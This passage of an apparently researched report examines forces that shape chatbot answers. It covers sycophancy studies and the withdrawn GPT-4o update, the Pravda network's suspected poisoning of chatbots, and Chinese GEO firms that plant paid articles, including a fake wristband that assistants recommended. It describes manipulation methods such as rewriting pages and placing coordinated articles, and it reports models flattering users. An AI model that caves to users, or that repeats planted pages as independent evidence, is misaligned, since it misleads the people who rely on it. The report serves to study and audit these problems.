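| Mistral 7B | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Average of 14 models | 77% | 29% |

These rates apply to prompts that invited the behavior, so they are little evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations. The researchers also tested the models without the private system prompts that companies use in their apps. All the models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as history.

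Despite its name, the "user retention" test did not measure whether users stayed longer. Mistral 7B scored 93%, although anyone can download and run it without paying Mistral. Models may simply learn friendly talk from their training data, whether or not it makes money for their developers.

The brand bias scores are also hard to interpret. The Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but a model's answers alone don't show what its designers intended. GPT-4's praise of itself in 2024 may have been accurate. A better test would have every company's models rank the same products. If GPT-4 placed itself first and its competitors' models placed it third, that would be good evidence of favoritism.

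### Approval is not the same as revenue

Good evidence shows that training for approval can make models flatter people, but the evidence that flattery makes money is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did. El and Zou's models competed for sales, but the buyers were mostly simulated, and the texts were sales pitches, which readers expect to be one-sided.

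OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in its accounts of the update, but it lists usage patterns among the results it considers before a release. A product that people use more should bring in more subscriptions and advertising. But OpenAI also withdrew a model that its test users had liked, presumably because it expected flattery to reduce users' trust. Outsiders can't run an experiment to settle whether flattery is good for business, but a provider could randomly give some users a less agreeable version for several months, then compare cancellations, usage and the accuracy of the answers.

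### What providers have promised

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even if users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models earlier. The promise to block launches matters most, because the testers' doubts did not stop the April release. Volunteers may help less, since people who enjoy flattery may not report it.

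OpenAI also said it would put more weight on long-term satisfaction. In the glucosamine example, this would help only if the user eventually learned the truth. Someone whose knees got better on their own could remain satisfied with the false answer for years. In January 2026, the company pledged not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but that pledge does not cover optimizing for user approval.

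OpenAI also promised more personalization as a remedy, including a choice of personalities. This could help users who want blunt answers, but OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Williams and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because a model with more information about its users can also identify which of them reward bad advice.

Providers can also restrict what their customers train models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem voluntarily and suggest that regulators require sycophancy audits before release.

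### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models still defer to users, some much more than others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 short exchanges. In the main test, a model judged whether someone in a brief story had acted wrongly, the user responded, and the model judged again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models changed their verdicts with the user's response than with it deleted.

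| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Which model looks most sycophantic depends on whether the user states an opinion or merely challenges the model. Across ten of the models, the rankings for these two cases were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 did not give way in either case. The effects were much larger on stories where a model's own verdict varied from one attempt to the next, so an average over mostly easy questions understates the risk in difficult ones.

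These stories have no certain answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer far more often than in the control, usually without showing any new calculation, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when challenged, and then usually reached the correct answer. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, although Sonnet was correcting itself rather than giving in to the user as Haiku did.

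*Room to Reconsider*, another 2026 study, found that when models have enough room in their replies to finish reasoning, they correct themselves under pressure more than they cave in. When they don't, measures that suppress caving in also suppress self-correction. Nine of Huang and Zhang's eleven models ran with little or no reasoning, so the same models may do better in apps that let them reason first. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes existing tests for holding details constant, such as the number of turns and the wording of the user's objection, which makes scores from different tests hard to compare.

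*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put 42,000 plain factual questions to 14 models and found that users' opinions still swayed every model, regardless of size. The user's claimed expertise mattered less than earlier research had suggested.

Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training for approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, as they might any other statement in their input. In its experiments, models more often sided with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicted it, which is hard to explain by approval-seeking alone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the stages of training, and its title disputes the usual explanation. The GPT-4o update remains good evidence that changes to feedback training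 can make sycophancy worse. But if models also defer to users for other reasons, a provider that stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would still have to teach its models when to believe a user's claim.

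## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

Outsiders can also try to change what chatbots say without the provider's help or knowledge. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

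In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogs false claims, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods a third of the time. That October, academic researchers put the figure at 5% and argued that chatbots repeated the falsehoods because they lacked reliable sources on some subjects, not because Russia had manipulated them.

### Millions of articles, few readers

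The sites publish no original reporting. Software copies items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites for particular countries, languages, organizations or politicians. The translation is crude and often renders the BRICS group of countries as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. It randomly chose ten of the network's 97 sites and counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025. The average was 213 articles per site, or about 20,000 every two days for the whole network. People often cite the 3.6 million figure as the number of articles published in 2024, but it is an extrapolation from the 2025 sample.

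The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. Without that site, the same method would give about 2 million articles a year. But the sample missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, a later NewsGuard report (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), gives a figure of 6.3 million articles for 2025. It counts only 115 false claims in them, so the network repeats itself a great deal.

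Hardly anyone reads these articles. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the American Sunlight Project checked had eight subscribers or fewer. The network's 12 working accounts on X had at most 57 followers each, and they all followed one another.

### The LLM grooming hypothesis

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably writes for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in the hope that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, will absorb and repeat it. As evidence, it pointed to the volume of articles, the effort put into search engine optimization, and how unpleasant the sites are to use. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap, and their home pages sometimes don't scroll.

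It also considered two other motives, which could operate alongside grooming. The network may be trying to saturate the web so that other sites and Wikipedia pick up its stories, or to have people see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes claims more believable.

NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025, Dougan told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist for Russia had thought of influencing AI this way, but NewsGuard doesn't present Dougan as one of the network's operators.

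The evidence of intent is therefore circumstantial. A contractor paid by volume might build the same ugly, unread sites without thinking about chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Russian campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. But the articles could still affect chatbots, whatever the operators intend.

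### Two audits

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed that it was true, and a "malign" one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

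On April 22, 2025, Alyukov and his colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 questions. Five were about claims taken from NewsGuard, three were about well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five were about obscure details from Pravda stories. Each chatbot answered every question eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
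|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims, three wordings) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% (21 answers) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% (56 answers) | 8.2% (34 answers) |
| Used a Pravda link to support a false claim | Not reported | 1.0% (4 answers) |

The audits differ far less on how often chatbots link to Pravda sites than on how often they repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard's 33.6% also doesn't measure the network's influence, because chatbots could have picked up the false claims from the original sources that the network copies. The figure amounts to about 151 answers, at least 95 of which had no link to a false Pravda story. Some of those links are missing because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

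### Why the results differ

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain, and list its sources with links. Their question didn't presuppose the falsehood, and the request for sources may have made the chatbots more careful. They also used no equivalent of the malign prompts, which made up a third of NewsGuard's test. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three kinds of prompt, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the results without the malign ones.

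NewsGuard also defined failure more broadly. It counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Of the 30 answers in their audit that cited Pravda without supporting the falsehood, ten described "conflicting reports" and another ten called the claim unverified. Counting these 20 as failures would raise their failure rate from 5% to about 10%. The rate could be higher still if some hedged answers cited other sites, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

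The choice of chatbots also matters, because some perform much worse than others. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which covered false claims of all kinds, Inflection's Pi repeated 57% of them and Claude repeated 10%, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. An average over ten chatbots gives Pi as much weight as ChatGPT, though far fewer people use Pi. In the academic audit, 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini.

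Timing may also have played a part. Both audits asked chatbots whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested said they had. One cited a Pravda article from February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report. By the time Alyukov and colleagues asked in April, fact-checkers had had two months to respond, and NewsGuard had identified the story as false in its report. Publishing an audit can make its questions easier for chatbots tested later.

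Outsiders can check the academic audit more easily, since Alyukov and colleagues published all their questions and data. NewsGuard published its scoring rules and some examples, but not the full set of questions or the results for each chatbot. The reasons for its figure are therefore harder to establish, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. A chatbot that searches for a well-known claim finds newspapers and fact-checkers, but a search for a detail that only Pravda sites have mentioned leads it to those sites.

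When the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, no chatbot cited Pravda, but Copilot cited it all eight times when they asked the same question about Armenia. Journalists have debunked the well-known Russian claims about Ukraine at length, but few have written about the Armenian version. Even a question about two dozen CIA laboratories in Ukraine, which closely matched a Pravda story, produced no citations of Pravda, presumably because the chatbots found plenty of reliable pages about Ukrainian laboratories in general.

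The researchers found that narrow questions made Pravda citations significantly more likely, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears because their statistical test treats 416 answers to only 13 questions as independent. All 34 citations came from answers to five questions, none of which was among the three general ones. If five of the 13 questions were chosen at random, there would be about a 20% chance that none of them was general.

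Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini supported false claims more often than any other chatbot, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Its answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons, versus 3–4% for the others, so its answers may often have been guesses.

The main objection to the explanation is that propagandists can create data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from an organization that tracks disinformation, describes voids as blind spots that adversaries can "create and exploit". The easiest way to create one is to invent an event, because every page about it is false until fact-checkers notice. Companies can exploit the same kind of gap by planting articles that praise a product nobody has independently reviewed.

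Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that Pravda does it. They argue that the network copies pro-Kremlin news indiscriminately, and that it would concentrate on obscure topics if it wanted to exploit voids. But a network that can publish millions of articles cheaply doesn't need to find the voids first, because if it covers everything, some of its articles will fill them.

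The researchers also expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all types of question. That is reasonable if the network has shifted a model's general picture of the war. If the network works through search, it should succeed mainly on questions that other sources don't cover, which is what the audit found. The data-void and grooming explanations could both be true, because data voids explain where planted pages work, while grooming is a theory about why someone planted them. To test for grooming, researchers need evidence of the operators' plans or behavior, which chatbots' answers can't provide.

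### Training or retrieval

Neither audit was designed to separate what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching. NewsGuard tested the ordinary consumer products, and Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same model with search on and off. If a false claim appears only with search on, it comes from the search results. A claim that persists with search off must come from the model itself, though the model could have guessed it rather than learned it in training.

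A working link to a particular article almost certainly comes from a search, and Alyukov and colleagues found no invented links. The Azov story was also too recent for most released models to have learned it in training. Retrieval therefore explains at least some of Pravda's appearances in chatbots' answers.

The spread of web search may also have led chatbots to repeat more falsehoods in general. In NewsGuard's audits, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. NewsGuard attributes the rise to live search, Mezha reports. But chatbots were also declining fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A chatbot that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong, even if its sources haven't changed.

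Pravda's articles have only recently begun to appear in large numbers in a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take text. It found 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers find its pages by providing a directory, as many ordinary sites do.

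DFRLab could not test whether models had memorized these articles. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The method can detect memorization, since the model completed an article from the state broadcaster RT almost word for word.

DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own results give reason for doubt. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation's site, Reliable Russian News, in 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Developers filter and deduplicate their data, and a network that posts the same article on dozens of sites is an obvious target. The 40,000 articles are also a tiny share of Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain about 2 billion items, although they could have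 more influence on subjects that few other pages cover.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) suggests that the effects of training data are hard to predict. The experiment compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had trained further: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users, and Saiga for Russian users. Open models don't search the web unless someone adds that ability, so this kind of test reflects training alone.

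The researchers presented ten disputes about the war and Ukrainian history in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In each, the model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian narrative. When they asked in Russian and required the model to analyze the arguments first, the average shares for the factual position were:

| Model | Intended users | Share for the factual position |
|---|---|---|
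| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

The Russian-oriented model thus resisted Russian propaganda most, and one of the Ukrainian-oriented models resisted it least. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa may have been trained on little political argument in Russian, while Saiga may have been trained on Russian-language texts that rebut the propaganda. They did not examine the training data, so this is a guess.

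The percentages are also a strange way to measure belief. Gemma's answer described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as much stronger, but gave that position 35%. When the researchers asked for a short answer, the figure was 75%. The experiment shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on language and wording, but it doesn't test whether Pravda's articles had any effect.

### Links in Wikipedia and Community Notes

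Pravda could also reach chatbots through more reputable sites. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the network, and DFRLab published the results in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* in March 2025. They found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Nearly four fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English.

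Wikipedia matters because developers use it to train models and search engines rank it highly. But a link in a footnote doesn't copy the Pravda article into Wikipedia. A model might learn a false claim from the sentence that the footnote supports, and DFRLab doesn't report how many of those sentences were false. Many of the Wikipedia pages with these links were biographies or chronologies of the war. The most frequently linked site, crimea-news.com, sounds like a local newspaper, so some editors probably cited it in good faith.

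The researchers also found 153 links in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. Most of the notes cited Pravda to debunk it. Even these links could help the network. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that search engines tend to rank a page higher when more sites link to it, so articles exposing Pravda may push it up the results. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

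### The audits of 2026

Later audits have disagreed as widely as the first two. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated more than 28% of false news claims of all kinds.

That April, NewsGuard tested Claude on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Marchl and her colleagues report that Claude repeated them in three of 20 answers to innocent or leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. They call this a sharp increase from the previous year, when Claude cited such sources in 4% of comparable answers. But with only 20 answers, the true rate of repetition could be from about 3% to 38%, so the increase may be due to chance.

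In August, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR published a more reassuring test, which put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot caught the error, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The question was as leading as the one about Truth Social, but it concerned a major event that many reliable outlets had covered.

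In October 2026 GDI tested the opposite case, asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects where it had first established that a data void existed. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their 128 answers, respectively. "Contested" is a looser standard than "false", but the rates are still high for recent models.

The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), came out in December. It describes an automated system for testing chatbots on many more questions than people could assess by hand. Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when asked about Ukraine in general rather than about a Kremlin narrative. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

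Greene and Shapiro blame the higher estimates mainly on the small scale of earlier audits. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't by itself make it too high. The choice of questions seems more important, and it can also reconcile their findings with GDI's. If one in a hundred questions about the war fell into a data void, a 70% failure rate on those questions would affect only 0.7% of all answers about the war. Nobody outside the providers knows how often people ask such questions, so Alyukov and colleagues want companies to release aggregated data on what users ask.

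### Keeping the network out

Providers can quickly block known Pravda sites, but NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new addresses and that the same claims remain available from the sources it copies. GDI proposes a continually updated list of sites to exclude, which would help with the new addresses but only partly with the copied sources. Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the voids, for instance by having search companies work with news organizations to cover neglected subjects before propagandists do.

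A chatbot could catch some fabrications by checking the alleged source. In NewsGuard's April test, Claude said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had deserted. The claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo, and Claude cited a Pravda site for it. A search of *Le Point*'s website would have turned up no such report.

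## Paid articles written for AI assistants in China

Some Chinese marketing companies openly advertise that they write for AI assistants. For a fee, they publish articles praising a client's product on websites that the assistants search, and promise that the assistants will recommend it. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed two assistants recommending a wristband that did not exist. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang et al., November 2026) linked 466,357 apparently paid articles to one network of accounts, and found that assistants cited pages from the network.

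### From a research paper to a paid service

Generative engine optimization (GEO) began as a way to help website owners who were losing visitors to AI search. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) took the top five Google results for each of 1,000 test questions and had a language model rewrite one result per question, chosen at random. They then gave all five results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations.

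They scored a page's visibility by the share of the answer that cited it, with earlier sentences counting for more. If sentence *i* of an *n*-sentence answer has *wᵢ* words, the page's score is

*V* = Σ *wᵢ* exp(−*i*/*n*) / Σ *wᵢ*,

where the top sum covers only the sentences that cite the page. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about twice as much as a last sentence of the same length. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the cited pages in each answer added up to 100. The table shows five of the nine kinds of rewriting they tested.

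| Change to the page | Visibility | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Adding quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Citing sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Repeating keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

The pages share a fixed total of visibility, so one page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added citations to all five pages, the visibility of the fifth-ranked page rose by 115% and that of the top page fell by 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones, but it could also help pages that Google had ranked low for good reason.

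Later work made the rewriting cheaper. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues had language models compare pages that AI search engines used heavily with pages they used little, and turned the differences into rules. They trained a small model to apply the rules at less than 1% of the cost of a large one, and also rewarded it for preserving each page's main points. Their systems raised the pages' visibility by an average of 36% without making the search engines' answers worse.

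These gains depend on the answering model reading the page. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) points out that several benchmarks, including Aggarwal and colleagues', put the rewritten text straight into the model's input beside a fixed set of competitors. On the real web, a search has to find the page first, so GEO companies sell placement as well as writing.

In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a digital-industry association in Beijing, describes a typical job. The GEO company agrees with the client which assistants and keywords to target, collects the client's own material, then plans articles and chooses where to publish them. It asks the assistants the same questions before and after publication, and considers the job done if the client appears only in the later answers. Many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford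 advertising on the big platforms. Sellers of health products and cosmetics are especially keen, because their margins are high and their industries have few established standards.

That before-and-after check is weak evidence that the articles worked. When Tang and colleagues asked an assistant the same question three times, the three answers agreed on whether to name a given brand in only 71% of cases, so a company that repeats the question will sometimes see its client named by chance.

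### Where optimization becomes deception

A manufacturer that adds a true, sourced statistic to its website helps its readers as well as itself, but the technique doesn't depend on the statistic being true. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to an article about work. The paper gives no source for the number, yet the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

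An accurate article can also deceive readers if a client secretly paid for it. Tang and colleagues note that Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabeled online articles that promote products. By that standard, a secretly paid article is covert advertising even if everything in it is true.

The deception is worse when one company publishes the same praise through dozens of accounts, because an assistant may treat them as independent sources. A GEO salesman quoted in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* sells the service on this basis, saying that a model cross-checks information from many places, so the job is to supply a complete "chain of evidence" that the client is better than its rivals.

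### The wristband that did not exist

Huanqiu's article reproduces a report by China Central Television (CCTV), which broadcasts a consumer-rights show every March 15. For the 2026 show, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online store and invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten articles that praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and included made-up customer feedback. It then posted two of them from accounts the insider had prepared.

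Two hours later, the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 by name. The assistant repeated the false claims, recommended the wristband for middle-aged and older people, and relied on one of the new articles. This was an easy test because every page about the Apollo-9 was fake, making it a complete data void.

In a second, harder test, the insider published 11 articles over three days. Eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming a product, and two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations, ahead of real products.

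No assistant could have recommended an invented product before the articles appeared, so the articles must have caused the recommendations. This is better evidence of cause than a GEO company's check on a real brand. But CCTV didn't report the number of assistants the insider asked or the number of attempts, so the demonstration proves that the method can work but not how reliably. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported more broadly that companies could pay to make almost any product prominent in AI answers.

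The developers ByteDance and Alibaba responded cautiously, according to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026). ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its assistant, Doubao, and Alibaba said that they had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply may be true, but it doesn't address the problem, because a model that reasons correctly from a false page can still give a false answer.

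### The regulator's campaign

Cheng reported that China had no specific rules on GEO at the time of the broadcast. On April 30 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It was the second such campaign in two years, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that it covered "data poisoning" for the first time. GMT8 Press published what appears to be an English version of the launch notice, which lists malicious marketing through GEO and tampering with training data as forms of poisoning.

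The Cyberspace Administration of China's published results contain little about GEO. Its July bulletin, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts but doesn't separate GEO from other offenses. Its September bulletin, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), reports action against 49,000 accounts in the second phase and mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. Tang and colleagues write that the September bulletin named malicious GEO marketing, but they may have confused it with the launch notice.

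The trade continued after the broadcast. Beijing Youth Daily reported in June that the broadcast had made more people aware of the trade, and that GEO companies had switched to blander descriptions such as "source management". In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall after the broadcast. But titles that promised a ranking, which CCTV had used as an example, fell from 50% of the network's articles on the video site Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026.

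One bicycle brand's campaign kept its rankings until early September, then changed almost completely. Many of the new articles warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues note that the change coincided with the September bulletin but don't claim that the bulletin caused it. The connection looks doubtful because the bulletin doesn't mention GEO.

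### How the researchers found the network

Tang and colleagues needed to start from articles they knew were paid for, so they ordered two from a GEO company to promote a business they had invented. One appeared on Bilibili, which also hosts written articles, and the other on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360.

The researchers used the accounts that published these articles to find others. Their software collected each account's article titles, used a language model to pick out the names of likely clients, and discarded names that were too general or too well known. It then searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baidu's self-publishing platform Baijiahao for the remaining names, on the assumption that ordinary writers rarely post about the same obscure brand from several accounts on the same day.

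An account found in these searches counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. It might promote two or more clients, use the same title about a client as another account, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. The software then looked for new client names in the accepted accounts' titles and searched again.

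This process identified 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 of them and excluded 31 accounts that belonged to genuine news outlets. They classed 466,357 articles from the remaining 1,985 accounts as paid placements. Only the two articles they ordered themselves are certain to be paid. About 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. For the rest, the researchers inferred payment from the title's format, its resemblance to other titles or the account's history.

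A human annotator checked the membership rule on 72 Bilibili accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of these 65 and five of the other seven. Its precision (the share of accepted accounts that belonged) and recall (the share of belonging accounts that it accepted) were therefore both 60/65, or 92.3%. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because accepting all 72 accounts would have given a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. The sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, too few to show whether the rule can keep them out.

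An annotator also agreed with the software's labels for 89% of 153 articles. However, most of the articles were placements, and the paper's reported kappa of 0.52 implies that about 77% of the labels would have matched by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A kappa of 0.52 is usually considered moderate agreement, so the total of 466,357 is a rough estimate. The network could also be larger than the researchers measured, since they estimate that they found only about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach.

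Like the Pravda sites, the accounts have few human readers, and the median Bilibili account has nine followers. Most of the articles promote ordinary products. Among the network's smaller clients, consumer goods account for 36% of placements, health products for 17% and financial services for 14%. Rankings and buying guides grew from 16% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. One template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

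### How many cited pages came from the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories where the network was promoting a client, including liver pills, road bikes and stock advice. They based the wording on the titles of the network's articles. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve, and the researchers counted the network's share in three ways:

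- **Strict:** an account in the network published the page (4.5%).
- **Extended:** this adds pages whose title closely matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account (7.2%).
- **Broad:** this adds every other page that names the client (20%).

Suppose an assistant cites three pages about a brand of liver pills: a network account's post on Baijiahao, a copy of that post on a news portal, and a newspaper's independent review. The strict count includes only the original post and misses the copy. The extended count includes both, and the broad count also includes the review, even though it is honest journalism. Removing genuine news outlets and mistaken matches lowers the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

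The table gives the shares for five of the assistants. Its last two columns come from a second test, in which the researchers asked about 14 other clients and recorded whether the answer named the client and whether it named the category's leading brand.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Named the client | Named the category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
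| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The researchers report that every assistant cited pages attributable to the network, but for ChatGPT this is true only under the broad definition, so it may have cited ordinary coverage of the brands. The ChatGPT and Gemini results are a poor guide to the apps people use now, because the researchers tested older models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, through programming interfaces. They could not test Doubao from the United States.

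Wenxin's high share comes mainly from Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. Baijiahao supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations in the first test. Among accounts that had published articles for the clients, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

The researchers chose the questions because the network targets them, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use. The network's share should be much lower in a random sample of what people ask. GDI's test of data voids had the same limitation.

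### Whether the articles changed the answers

The second test also focused on the network's most active customers. To qualify, a client needed at least five placements a month in six of the previous twelve months, and at least 20 rankings or buying guides in total. Of the network's 320 smaller clients, 22 qualified, and the researchers tested 14 of them. Eight assistants answered each question three times. They named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category leader in 68%.

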